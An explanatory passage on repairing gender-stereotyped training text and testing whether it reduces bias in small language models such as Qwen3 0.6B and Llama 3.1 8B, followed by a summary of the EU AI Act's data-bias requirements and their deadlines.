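The unrepaired text did better than the repaired text on three of the four tests, and the difference on the fourth is negligible. Without the unrepaired column, the repairs would appear to have reduced bias on all four. Results for the smaller models were just as mixed. On CrowS-Pairs, for example, the repaired text did better than the unrepaired text for the 1-billion-parameter model (0.616 against 0.644) but worse for the smallest (0.538 against 0.513).

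A simpler test gave a clearer result. The models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a", with ten jobs that people associate with women and ten that they associate with men, a hundred times each. Görge and colleagues reported imbalance scores, which convert directly into the female share of the gendered words:

| Model and jobs | Original model | Unrepaired text | Repaired text |
|---|---|---|---|
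| Qwen3 0.6B, "female" jobs | 78% | 85% | 95% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, "male" jobs | 36% | 29% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, "female" jobs | 73% | 72% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, "male" jobs | 25% | 19% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "female" jobs | 71% | 60% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "male" jobs | 21% | 20% | 47% |

The repairs made every model more likely to write about women, whatever the job, because the swaps only changed men to women. This brought the two larger models close to an even split for "male" jobs, but worsened the existing skew toward women for "female" jobs.

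The gap between the two kinds of job is a better measure of the stereotype than either figure alone. For the largest model, it was 50 points originally, 40 after training on the unrepaired text and 27 after training on the repaired text. The gap was also narrowest after the repaired text for the other two models, although the smallest model was so close to 100% on "female" jobs that its figure could change little. So the repairs weakened the link between jobs and gender, but the standard benchmarks mostly did not detect the change.

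The experiment is weaker evidence about pretraining, because the models were trained on 18.7 million tokens of repaired text only after learning from far more unrepaired text. Removing a few thousand stereotypes from a small corpus can't erase the ones a model has already learned. Görge and colleagues cite earlier evidence that swapping words often hides a model's bias instead of removing it. They also describe a study that trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on differently filtered text. Filtering out toxic text made those models less likely to produce it, but also worse at recognising it. Deleting sentences with women in the Victim role could have a similar drawback, since a model trained on little text about violence against women may be bad at recognising it in a user's account.

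### The EU's AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to examine training and test data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

Annex XI covers general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots. It requires technical documentation that describes the training data, including "methods to detect identifiable biases", as Díaz and colleagues quote it. Documenting these methods is a much weaker duty than correcting the biases they detect.

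The documentation duty has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The 2024 text set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the rules on most high-risk systems, but that date may no longer hold. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

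Neither provision prescribes a way to measure bias in text. Görge and colleagues complain that the standards and codes of practice meant to fill in the details also give little concrete guidance on unstructured data. A provider could report frame counts with a hand-checked error rate for each group, but the wording of Annex XI also allows a method as crude as counting pronouns.
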